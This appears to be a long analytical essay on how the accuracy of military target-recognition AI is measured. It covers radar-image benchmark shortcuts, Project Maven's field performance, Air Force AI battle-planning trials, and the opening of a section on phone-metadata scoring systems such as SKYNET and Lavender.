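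In the standard test, a model learns to identify ten vehicle types from 3,671 images and is tested on 3,203 others. The two sets differ mainly in the radar's depression angle (its viewing angle below the horizontal), which is 17° in training and 15° in the test. The radar circled the vehicles, and *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that it viewed them from almost identical compass directions in both sets. *SAIPAS* (2025) adds that all images of a given type show the same physical scene. Most types are also represented by only one vehicle. A model can therefore do well by recognising the same vehicle on the same ground from a slightly lower angle.

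Deep networks score about 99% on this test, but they could get much of that score without using the part of the image that shows the vehicle. In *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017) noted that some methods had classified MSTAR images well even with the targets hidden, and they collected a new dataset in response. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) reports that a network other researchers trained on the background alone was right more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

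In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of 128 by 128 pixel MSTAR radar images, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A modern network trained and tested on these frames identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time. When only the central 64 by 64 pixels were blacked out, accuracy was 74.9%. The network did almost as well without the ground right beside the vehicle, so it was not relying only on that ground.

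This network had the protections that Branwen lists. It was pretrained on a large set of photographs, and Shaya varied the images during training. Each image's contrast was also rescaled using only the visible pixels, so overall brightness could not have been the main clue. Differences between the two sites where the MSTAR teams worked cannot explain the result either, because a network that could identify only the site, and then guessed among the vehicle types there, would be right about 20% of the time. The network must have learned something more specific about where each vehicle stood. Shaya notes that the details of the MSTAR collection that might explain this are not public.

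A network that can use the background may not do so when given the whole image. In the same study, a network given only the central 64-pixel square scored 98.5%, so the vehicle and its immediate surroundings were enough for nearly the full score. To test whether networks trained on whole images use the background, other researchers have altered the test images. Shaya summarises several of these studies. When one group removed the background, accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as low as when they hid the vehicle (27%). Some of that fall may have come from the blacked-out areas, which were not in the training images. Another group avoided this problem by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with other real ones, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

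A vehicle's radar shadow falls outside the vehicle but is a legitimate clue to its shape. In a 2018 study that Shaya also describes, Heiligers and Huizing reached 77.0% accuracy from shadows alone. But when they examined which parts of the image influenced their network, they found that it relied on the surrounding ground for six of the ten vehicle types.

The standard test cannot reveal that a network has overfitted to the ground around a vehicle. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) explains that the ground is correlated with the vehicle type in both the training and test images, so such a network loses little accuracy between them, although what it has learned about the ground is useless elsewhere. One clue to the vehicle type is how bright the vehicle is compared with the ground. When the researchers varied this ratio at random, the background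 mattered less, but large networks still learned its texture. Developers have also had three decades to adjust their methods to the same published test images, and the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) recommends a new test whose answers stay secret.

Experiments like Shaya's are good at isolating a cause. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* says testers should show that an outcome occurs when a condition is present and does not occur when it is absent. In a laboratory, researchers can remove either the tank or the background from an image and change nothing else, which they cannot do in a real strike.

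### Training on simulated vehicles

Armies seldom have thousands of radar images of an enemy's newest vehicle, so developers would like to train on simulated ones. The usual test of this idea uses SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment), a dataset that the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019. It contains 1,345 pairs, each with a real radar image and a simulated image of the same vehicle type from the same angle. At least some of the real images come from MSTAR. Software produces the simulated images by tracing how radar waves would bounce off a detailed three-dimensional computer model of the vehicle.

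In one common test on the SAMPLE dataset, a model trains only on simulated images at depression angles of 14° to 16° and then classifies real images at 17°. *IRASNet* (2024) reports scores of about 94% for an earlier method, AM-CNN, in tests of this kind. Those scores are impressive for a model trained without real images, but several features of the dataset make the task easier than it would be in practice.

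The Air Force researchers matched the simulations to the real vehicles using detailed records of them. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) considers this unlikely to be possible in operations, where the vehicle on the ground may differ significantly from the computer model. SAMPLE also has no variants of any vehicle type, and it covers only compass directions between 10° and 80°, less than a fifth of the full circle. The researchers also shifted each real image so that the vehicle was in exactly the same position as in the matching simulated image. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* objects that this requires a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle. To choose that image, an analyst would already have to know what the vehicle was.

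The ground is the least realistic part of the simulated images. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) describes it as a uniform random surface that differs noticeably from real ground in its graininess and in how strongly it reflects radar. This probably makes the test harder. It may also make the test more informative than the standard MSTAR test in one respect, because a model trained on uniform artificial ground has less chance to learn which field each tank stood in. The model can still rely on the contrast between the vehicle and the ground. *IRASNet* measures this with a further test set that changes the brightness of the real vehicles relative to their surroundings.

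Developers can also train on images from more than one simulator, as in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), presumably so that the model does not learn the peculiarities of any one of them. They still have difficulty finding out what an enemy vehicle really looks like.

### New terrain, angles and sensors

Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. Between April 2023 and October 2024, their contractors flew a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory site, woodland, sandstone terrain and bare soil. The drone's radar imaged the vehicles at four depression angles, in two frequency bands and in four polarizations (combinations of the orientations of the waves sent and received). Liu and colleagues count 194,324 images, but Shaya found that this total includes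 each image twice, in two map projections, and counted 97,375 without the duplicates.

With so many conditions recorded, researchers can train a model under some of them and test it under others. Liu and colleagues did this with ten classifiers. The table gives their results for HiViT, a general-purpose network; SARATR-X, a HiViT network first trained on about 180,000 radar images; and whichever of the ten did best. Random guessing would be correct 2.5% of the time.

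| What changes between training and test | HiViT | SARATR-X | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing (random split)** | 86.8% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| **Frequency band** | 70.7% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| **Polarization** | 67.1% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| **Depression angle: 15° to steeper angles** | 31.4% | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| **Compass direction: one sixth of the circle to the rest** | 22.8% | 26.4% | 29.0% |
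| **Scene: open ground to city, factory and woodland** | 15.8% | 19.5% | 33.6% |

The 96.4% score in the first row is probably too high, for the same reason as with the random split of drone images in the previous section. The radar recorded each view in four polarizations, which count as separate images. If each image independently had a 70% chance of going into the training set, about 97% of the test images would have at least one other image of the same view in that set.

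Changing the sensor settings reduced accuracy moderately, and changing the angle or scene reduced it far more. In woodland, SARATR-X identified 2.7% of the vehicles correctly, about what guessing among 40 types would give. HDANet was the most accurate network in new scenes, but it had scored only 89.1% on the random split, behind four others, so a buyer who chose by that score would have rejected it. Part of its training was to outline the vehicle, which may have helped it ignore the surroundings.

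Shaya repeated the background experiment on this dataset with the same network. The row for new scenes gives results for models trained on open ground and tested in the city, the factory and the woodland.

| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MSTAR** | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% |
| **ATRNet-STAR, random split** | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% |
| **ATRNet-STAR, new scenes** | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% |

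The more varied dataset did not stop networks from using the background as a shortcut. On the random split, a network that was never shown the vehicle was right 63.3% of the time. In new scenes, the background lowered accuracy, which was eight percentage points higher when Shaya hid it.

Yet the background explains only a small part of the fall. On held-out images from the open-ground scenes, the networks scored 96.8% with whole images and 94.7% with the vehicle only. In new scenes, accuracy fell by 74 points with whole images and 64 points with the vehicle only. The "vehicle only" square still included some ground, because it was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle fitted in a box of 45. Buildings and trees can also hide part of a vehicle from the radar or add their own echoes to it, as Liu and colleagues show with images of the same car in three settings. Viewing angle may also have affected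 the results. The drone sampled compass directions 30° apart in the open-ground scenes and 5° apart in the city, so some city views had no close match in training. But accuracy was almost as low at the factory, where the spacing was also 30°.

Angles are easier to study, because a radar operator always knows them. Shaya trained networks on every possible selection of the four depression angles, always with 230 images per vehicle type, and tested them at the angles left out. Average accuracy fell from 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away to 39% at a gap of 30° and 26% at a gap of 45°. Covering more angles with the same number of images did not help. A network trained only at 30° scored 71.0% when tested at 45°, but one trained on images split between 15° and 30° scored 63.9%, because it had fewer images at 30°, the angle closer to the test.

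More training images may not help much either if they are taken at an angle far from the test angle. Liu and colleagues trained the same family of network at 15° with more than twice as many images per type as Shaya used. Their network did better at 30° (63.2% against 54.6%) but no better at 60° (21.3% against 22.4%). The two studies differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### What large pretrained models add

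SARATR-X is a foundation model, a large network that learns general features from broad data before developers adapt it to a task. It was trained to fill in hidden parts of radar images. This training raised its score above that of plain HiViT by 18.5 points when the frequency band changed and 17.5 when the polarization changed, but by only 3.7 when the scene changed. Its score in the changed scene was still 77 points below its score on the random split.

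Shaya found that SARATR-X could also extract more from the background than the network trained on photographs, by 5.9 points on MSTAR and 4.2 on ATRNet-STAR, although the two scored almost the same on whole images. This may be because a network learns a lot about the texture of terrain when it is trained to fill in radar images, but Shaya has not tested this explanation. It is also unclear which network is better in new scenes. SARATR-X did worse than the photograph-trained network in Shaya's test but better in Liu and colleagues' test, so the ranking seems to depend on how researchers do the final training.

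Models that combine images and language are newer to this field. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, adapted one with about seven billion parameters to MSTAR and report 98% accuracy. They hope such a model could also describe targets in words and answer questions about them. However, they warn that the results may be skewed because three of the eleven categories came from Redstone Arsenal in 1995 and the other eight from Eglin Air Force Base in 1996. A model that recognised the ground at Redstone would have only three categories left to choose from. Much smaller networks score about as high on MSTAR, and the result does not show how the model would perform on terrain it has not seen.

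### Vehicles missing from the list, and decoys

These percentages are not error rates in war. Each image in ATRNet-STAR is centred on or near one vehicle of a listed type, and the model only has to identify the type. It never has to determine whether a vehicle is present, so the tests cannot measure a false positive rate or precision. The forty types are all civilian, and mistaking one small car for another would hardly matter to a targeting cell. Liu and colleagues combined them with MSTAR's ten types in a further test, on which SARATR-X scored 85.2%. But the military and civilian images came from different radars, countries and decades, so a model could tell the two groups apart without using any features of the vehicles.

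The test conditions also made recognition easier for the models. The contractors mostly flew at night in dry weather with a light breeze, and kept the vehicles a set distance apart. *Definitions and Performance Measures* mentions conditions that testers tend to forget, such as a vibrating aircraft or dead insects on the window in front of an infrared sensor. Military trials, covered in the next section, are closer to the conditions of use.

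A fixed list also causes problems when a vehicle is not on it or has incomplete reference images. Shaya simulated an incomplete library by training the networks on all 40 types at one depression angle but on only 30 of them at the angle used for the test. When the two angles were 15° and 60°, the networks correctly identified 9.0% of the images of the ten missing types, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at 60°. They assigned 89.5% of the images of missing types to one of the other 30 types, whereas random answers would have done so 75% of the time.

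According to Shaya, the networks learned to associate the look of a 60° image with the 30 types they had seen at that angle. They identified those 30 types correctly 68.6% of the time, so a user who checked only those types would have had little reason to worry about the others. The effect almost disappeared when the angles differed by only 15°. Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident, although the experiment counted labels, not confidence scores.

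This suggests a simple way for software to abstain without relying on the model's own confidence. The software can compare the angle of a new image with that of the nearest reference image for each possible type, and pass the case to an analyst if the difference is large. This would not help with a vehicle missing from the reference library.

Testers can include "confusers" in an experiment, meaning objects that resemble targets but are not the ones sought, and measure how many the system rejects. *Definitions and Performance Measures* also suggests a category called "other", and says that a programme's funders sometimes test a system on vehicles outside the agreed list and then complain that it missed them. Adding vehicles to the list would not prevent every error. Several armies use the T-72 tank, so a system that recognises the type perfectly may still be unable to tell an enemy's T-72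 from an ally's.

Decoys raise a similar difficulty, because a system that labels a good decoy as a tank has matched the shape correctly and still produced a false positive. The chapter recommends counting detections of decoys separately, and warns that a test that ignores them may not predict performance in operations. A vehicle's appearance can also change without any intent to deceive, for instance when its turret turns or a tree covers half of it. The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) says that recognition systems should be able to handle such changes, as well as unfamiliar vehicle types and deliberate interference.

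Researchers also study physical alterations designed to make a classifier misidentify a target's type. A recent example, *SAIPAS*, simulated such alterations on MSTAR images. This limits what the result can show about a system in use, because a classifier trained on MSTAR may rely partly on the surrounding grass and could respond differently to an altered tank than one that had learned to recognize the tank itself.

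## Military trials and the reported accuracy of systems in service

Much of what outsiders know about the accuracy of targeting software in the field concerns Project Maven, the Pentagon effort that produced the Maven Smart System, and comes from one reporter, Katrina Manson. She covered Maven for Bloomberg and published a book, *Project Maven* (2026), after hundreds of interviews. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book, Kraus (2026) notes that Maven's budget is classified and that the project has for years been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests. Manson's figures therefore depend on what insiders told or showed her, and outsiders cannot check them against the underlying tests.

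### Somalia, 2017

The US started Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, because it was filming far more than its analysts could watch. The first models came from commercial work. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson says that they could initially recognise the tiers of a wedding cake, a bridal veil and a groom's suit. To retrain them, the team needed labelled drone footage. Manson told The Wire China that the service members who volunteered to label it did so inconsistently, and that some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then hired a series of companies, with varying success.

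The deputy defense secretary, Robert Work, wanted the software in the field by the end of the year. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson explained to Hendrix (2026) that the team sent it to a base in Somalia partly because a failure there would upset few people. The software examined each video frame separately, so its markings flickered when it detected an object in one frame but not the next. It also marked far too much. The special operators found the markings distracting and soon disconnected the software.

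A model can score well when testers count frames and still produce boxes that flicker on an analyst's screen. For example, if it detects a man in 90% of the frames of a 30-frame-per-second video, the box around him will vanish in about three frames every second.

Maven sent someone with experience of analysing drone video to work beside the operators, and they began to adjust how the software displayed its results. For example, a solid blob over a person could hide a weapon on his shoulder, which an open box would leave visible. The operators sometimes found the software useful, but according to Kraus, more than half of its detections were still wrong, meaning its precision was below 50%. Its mistakes included labelling clouds as school buses.

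A much better figure was public at the time. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cited a report by the news site Defense One that, a week after combat trials began, the software could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. This doesn't necessarily contradict Manson's account. If a video shows 100 people and vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 100 bushes, rocks and clouds, it has found 80% of the objects, but 56% of its detections are wrong. An official promoting the software could truthfully quote the 80%, even though an operator watching the screen would remember how often its detections were wrong.

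### Jungle, snow and damaged tanks

In 2018 Maven spread to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, the software there at first mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings, but later improved. The models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that the rate in the Philippines was 30% or lower, and that the objects were different too. Neither account makes clear whether "success" means the share of objects that the software found or the share of its detections that were right.

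The colour of the background may not explain the whole drop. In the laboratory results in the previous section, Shaya's networks still lost most of their accuracy in new scenes when the surroundings were largely hidden. Trees also cover people and break up their outlines. Nobody seems to have tested the models on, for example, Filipino farmers photographed against sand, which would help to separate these causes.

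The problem returned when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and the US began using Maven to help Ukraine find targets. The models had trouble recognising tanks, and objects in snow. They also could not distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so staff could not use them to assess the damage from earlier strikes. Confusing the two is easy to overlook in accuracy figures, because a destroyed tank can still be counted as a tank, but a commander might fire a scarce missile at a wreck as a result.

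Manson told The Wire China that detection scores had collapsed to between 10% and 30%. The team redirected satellites, collected pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and asked its suppliers to retrain the models. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she describes calls to Microsoft and Amazon's cloud company for better algorithms and overnight retraining. The scores then began to recover, but she does not say how far. *Point, click, destroy* reports that training a single algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and that in 2021 and 2022 the team cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. If many of the new images showed the same convoy on the same road, they were worth far fewer than 10,000 independent examples, for the reason explained earlier with drone video.

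Retraining worked, but only after the war had started. Manson points out that this is a serious limitation for a force that hopes AI will give it an advantage in the opening days. Retraining also left many false alarms. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, long after its deployment in Ukraine.

### The comparison with human analysts

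In 2024 Manson reported for Bloomberg that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US 18th Airborne Corps. Such comparisons are rare. Maven's developers had long struggled to say whether their algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because they had no baseline for human performance.

Discussing a case in which American forces fired on their own side, a member of the Maven team argued to Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The corps' figures indicate that it can be, at least at identifying objects. A better argument from Maven's defenders is that algorithms and humans do different jobs. An algorithm can search an area too large for any human staff to cover and pass what it finds to a person for checking.

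Software that finds 60% of vehicles could easily find more in total than analysts who find 84%, because it can search more images. Suppose 1,000 vehicles are spread evenly over a region, and the analysts have time to study a tenth of the images. They would find 84 vehicles. Software that searched every image would find 600, but somebody would have to reject its false detections from the entire region. The software could also help on the images that analysts do study. If its misses were independent of theirs, together they would find about 94% of the vehicles in those images. In practice they would probably find fewer, since a vehicle under a tree is hard for both to detect.

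Defenders of these systems cite examples as well as calculations. During an American raid in Somalia, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Manson told Hendrix that even the person sent there to promote Maven had thought it would never work, and that this episode began to change the minds of its sceptical supporters. On another occasion, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him, but when the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second.

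These cases are good evidence that software can detect people whom trained observers miss, but weak evidence of how often it does, because supporters had reason to remember them and nobody has published a count of the people the software missed. The shepherd case also leaves out false alarms. A model that marked everything would also have marked the shepherd within a second, and operators in Somalia had complained of a model that marked nearly everything.

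The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software is used for. If staff use a person detector to look for civilians before a strike, mistaking a bush for a shepherd causes a delay. If they use it to look for fighters, the same mistake is a first step toward putting the bush, or anyone under it, on a target list. An army could sensibly set a low detection threshold for finding civilians and a much higher one for finding fighters, so success at finding civilians doesn't establish that the software is good enough to find fighters.

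### Ships and drones since 2023

Developers have since retrained or replaced the models behind all these figures, so the figures do not measure Maven's performance in late 2026. Some of Manson's more recent findings concern ships. In 2023 the US began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and it later showed General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Yet Manson told The Wire China that accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be", despite an enormous amount of data. On a drone boat with a single camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens can make the algorithm lose track of a ship.

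Manson also reports that attempts to put automatic target recognition on American drones have not succeeded, partly for organisational reasons. The algorithms arrived late, were difficult to fit to many types of drone, and competed with the manufacturers' own software, which she understands was built on less data.

Some in the military told Manson they would accept a higher error rate at sea than in a city. If commercial ships have had time to leave an area, they said, almost everything still in it belongs to the enemy, and a weapon that misses hits water. This argument relies on prevalence, since even a mediocre classifier has high precision when nearly every object is a target. It depends on the area being as clear of commercial ships as planners assume, and it doesn't address the risk to a force's own vessels.

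Air Force Times reports that every Ukrainian drone company that spoke with its sister publication Military Times leaves the final strike decision to a human operator. A representative of one company, Aero Center, said this was to prevent attacks on civilians. Human control over strikes is a separate matter from how often a drone's software recognises a target correctly.

In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt published by Breaking Defense, Manson calls AI "a narrow, faulty tool" whose limits the US military is still discovering. That is partly because Maven's chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, pushed minimally tested systems into active wars, believing that they would improve only through use. Much of the accuracy record therefore comes from operations rather than planned trials. The excerpt also gives an official's estimates of how many targets the US can now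 hit in a day, but these don't measure accuracy.

### A missile seen from above

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program performed well at first, when it processed slanting views of a single surface-to-surface missile. When it then processed data from a second sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead, Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time". Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* is the original report.

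Viewed at an oblique angle, a missile on a launcher shows its side, its height above the ground and the shape of the vehicle under it. From overhead, its height isn't visible, and the missile and launcher look like a narrow strip, which might resemble a fuel tanker or a stack of pipes. A model that has learned only the side view has little to match against an overhead image. The radar experiments in the previous section suggest that a change of angle alone can cause a drop this large.

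Besides the new angle, the data in Simpson's example came from a different sensor and showed several missiles instead of one. A model trained only on images of single missiles might treat two side by side as one strange object. The account does not show how much of the failure each change caused. Simpson also did not say how many images the program examined or what counted as a correct answer, and his "maybe" suggests that his figure was rough.

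Simpson was more worried by the program's confidence than by its accuracy. It was confident that it was right 90% of the time, which made it, in his words, "confidently wrong". An officer who ignored any answer with a confidence below, say, 80% might still have accepted nearly all the wrong ones. (The section on theory explains why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar data.) Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software.

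More images from more angles would probably have helped. Defense One notes that these are harder for an army to collect than for a maker of driverless cars, which can photograph as many pedestrians and streetlights as it needs. Pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are scarce, and those that exist are often taken from similar angles.

Air Force Times later made the result sound more dramatic by writing that the program scored roughly 25% "in real conditions", although Simpson had described an experiment in which staff changed the program's input data. The experiment is better evidence of how a change of sensor and angle can affect accuracy than of how an Air Force system performed in use.

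### Marines under a cardboard box

In Simpson's example the data changed because somebody switched sensors, but people can also change it on purpose. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, describes one such test in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), based on an account by Phil Root of DARPA. For six days, engineers trained a system to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day they put it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to approach from a long way off and touch it without being detected.

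All eight avoided detection. Two somersaulted the whole way, about 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, giggling as they moved. Another stripped the branches from a fir tree and walked along disguised as the tree. A human guard would presumably have noticed any of them, but the system had learned to recognise the appearance of a walking person, which none of them matched.

The test involved only eight people, too few to give a precise miss rate. They had been invited to try to fool the detector, so the result shows how badly a detector can do against deliberate evasion, not how it does on average. The account is also second-hand, from a book, and lacks the technical details. The result is still relevant to civilians, who often look unusual in a war without trying to. A detector that misses a Marine in a box could also miss a man carrying a mattress on his head, or a child under a blanket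 in a cart. If staff rely on it to confirm that a street is empty, such a miss could kill people who were not hiding.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

These numbers may count different things, so they don't show that, for example, Maven in 2024 was more than twice as good as Simpson's program. The table gives the origin of each figure and what it appears to count.

| When | System and place | Figure | What it appears to count | Origin |
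|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2017** | Maven, first combat trials | About 80% | "Accuracy" for people, vehicles and buildings | Trajectory Magazine, citing Defense One |
| **2017** | Maven, Somalia | More than half wrong | False detections as a share of all detections | Kraus, from Manson's book |
| **2018 or later** | Maven, Afghanistan and the Philippines | 70% and 30% | "Success", undefined | *Point, click, destroy*, from Manson's book |
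| **2021** | Experimental Air Force program | About 25% | Correct answers, after a change of sensor and angle | Defense One, quoting Simpson |
| **2022** | Maven, Ukraine before retraining | 10% to 30% | "Detection scores" | Manson in The Wire China |
| **After 2022** | Maven, Ukraine | 10 per square kilometre | False detections by area | *Point, click, destroy*, from Manson's book |
| **2024** | Maven and human analysts | 60% and 84% | Objects correctly identified | Manson for Bloomberg |

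A system's reported accuracy depends on the measure used and on how densely the targets are spread. Suppose that a version of Maven finds 60% of tanks and makes ten false detections per square kilometre. (These two published figures may not describe the same version, and the numbers of tanks here are invented.) If 100 tanks are parked in one square kilometre, it makes 60 correct detections and 10 false ones, a precision of 86%. If the same 100 tanks are scattered over 50 square kilometres, it makes 60 correct detections and 500 false ones, a precision of 11%. Any of 60%, 86% or 11% could honestly be reported as the software's accuracy.

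Each project sets its own scoring rule, and that choice can change the result just as much. If 20 of the 60 tanks that the software finds are wrecks, it scores 60 successes under a rule that counts every tank, but 40 under a rule that counts only tanks a commander would want to target.

A comparison is more reliable when the same people test both sides on the same images and score them by the same rule, as the corps may have done with its analysts. For the same reason, the falls in accuracy from Afghanistan to the Philippines and within Ukraine are fairly informative, provided the team used the same measure before and after. The direction and rough size of such a fall are more informative than either percentage alone.

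### Machine-written plans of attack

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), on a later step in targeting. In each one, software companies spent about two weeks developing tools with military staff, and the Air Force then compared plans made with and without the tools. These plans, called courses of action, might assign certain aircraft and weapons to a set of targets or move aircraft whose base has been damaged.

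According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times as fast in the first experiment without increasing errors. In the second, held in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, six companies and one military team built software that chose the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Major General Robert Claude said the software generated ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while the human staff generated three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense compares plans per minute and calculates a 400-fold difference in speed, but the software delivered its full set of plans only about 120 times as fast as the staff delivered theirs.

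The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) described the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. Claude told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". As an example, he told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that the software might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. Both official descriptions could be right, since people also make mistakes when they plan in a hurry. But an officer can miss an error like this more easily than an absurd one, and needs more expertise to correct it.

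According to the official release, one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, and two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 30% were invalid, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones, or about 90 per problem. No staff would read all 6,000, so the quality of the few that the software ranks highest matters more than the average, and a single validity rate for all solutions doesn't measure the quality of those few.

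Checking also uses up some of the time the software saves. An officer who spends more than about a minute and a half checking each of ten plans takes longer than the human staff took to write three. Stopping at the first good plan would keep much of the speed advantage but give up the choice among plans.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, staff from the US, Canada and the UK took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action met that standard. These figures appear in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article by an Air Force public affairs office. The Air Force ran the experiment and judged the plans itself, and it hopes to use such tools.

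Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, acknowledged the comparison's limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the staff unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and put them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people tended to forget or misremember the contents, while the best software did not. The company behind the 97% result had also reformatted all the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its tool could process them.

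Some of these points count in the software's favour, because real staff are also tired, rushed and faced with problems outside their training. Others make the gap look larger than it was. The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, chosen after the results were known, while the 48% figure is for all the human plans together. It would have been fairer to compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team.

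The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced its effects by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that weather was not a primary focus. Yet Claude's example of a bad plan from the previous experiment was a weapon that did not suit the weather. A tool with the same weakness could have reached 97% in the third experiment without anyone noticing the flaw.

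Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute. The Air Force has continued the series. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a sprint that ended in September 2026, in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew and researchers collected data on workload.

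In the second experiment, the software received its targets from someone else and only had to match weapons to them, so the rate of viable plans does not measure how many targets were correct. If the software had chosen the ideal weapon, aircraft and route to attack a barracks that had become a clinic two years earlier, the plan would still have counted as valid.

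## Systems that score people: SKYNET and Lavender

The planning tools in the Air Force's experiments received their targets from someone else. When the target is a person, the choice of target may depend on a score that software computes from phone records. Outsiders know two such systems in some detail, mostly from leaks and anonymous interviews. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used SKYNET to look for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan, and Israeli intelligence officers say that Lavender supplied names for air strikes in Gaza.

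### From phone records to a score

A mobile phone creates a record whenever it makes a call or connects to a new tower. This record, called metadata, includes the phone's identifying numbers, the time and the tower, but not what anyone said. Software condenses weeks of metadata into features, which are numbers such as how many towers a phone used, how many of its calls were incoming and how many nights it spent away from its usual area.

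The Intercept (2015), which published leaked NSA documents on SKYNET, reported that analysts searched for behaviour such as travelling from Peshawar to Lahore and back, frequently changing SIM cards or handsets, visiting airports, and using a phone only to receive calls. All of these can be innocent. Traders travel between cities, and people short of phone credit may wait for others to ring them.

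Developers train a model on the features of phones whose owners they think they have identified. The simplest method averages the known couriers' features and measures how close every other phone's features are to that average. A more powerful method, the random forest, builds many decision trees from random parts of the data. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone used more than thirty towers in a week, and ends in a vote for or against "courier". The share of votes in favour is the phone's score.

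That score is assigned to a phone, so before anyone can attack the owner, staff must establish who carries the phone now and where that person is. They can get either wrong even if the score is sound.

### Why "fighter" is harder to label than "tank"

A picture can't show whether someone belongs to an armed group, and membership is hard to define. In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, an intelligence officer asks whether someone is a Hamas operative if he helps the organisation without a salary, or if he has left it. Whoever prepares the training data has to answer such questions, and the model then applies the answers to everyone it scores.

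Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* explains that membership of a suspect network does not by itself make a person legally targetable. Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities depends largely on what he does, but metadata mostly shows whom he calls and where he goes. A model could therefore predict association very accurately without establishing whether a person may lawfully be targeted.

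Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt shall be considered a civilian. When Just Security examined the issue, the US Defense Department rejected this as a legal presumption in its manual and asked commanders to decide in good faith on the information they had. Neither text sets a percentage, so a score of 70 out of 100 has no fixed legal meaning.

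Known fighters are also an unrepresentative sample, because they are the ones an intelligence service has managed to identify. A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said that Israel did not routinely track junior Hamas operatives before the war, and that the army wanted Lavender in order to find them. If most of the known operatives were more senior, the model learned mainly from senior operatives but was used to find junior ones. This distribution shift would have existed before the first day of use, and measuring its effect would require a reliable list of the junior operatives.

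### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

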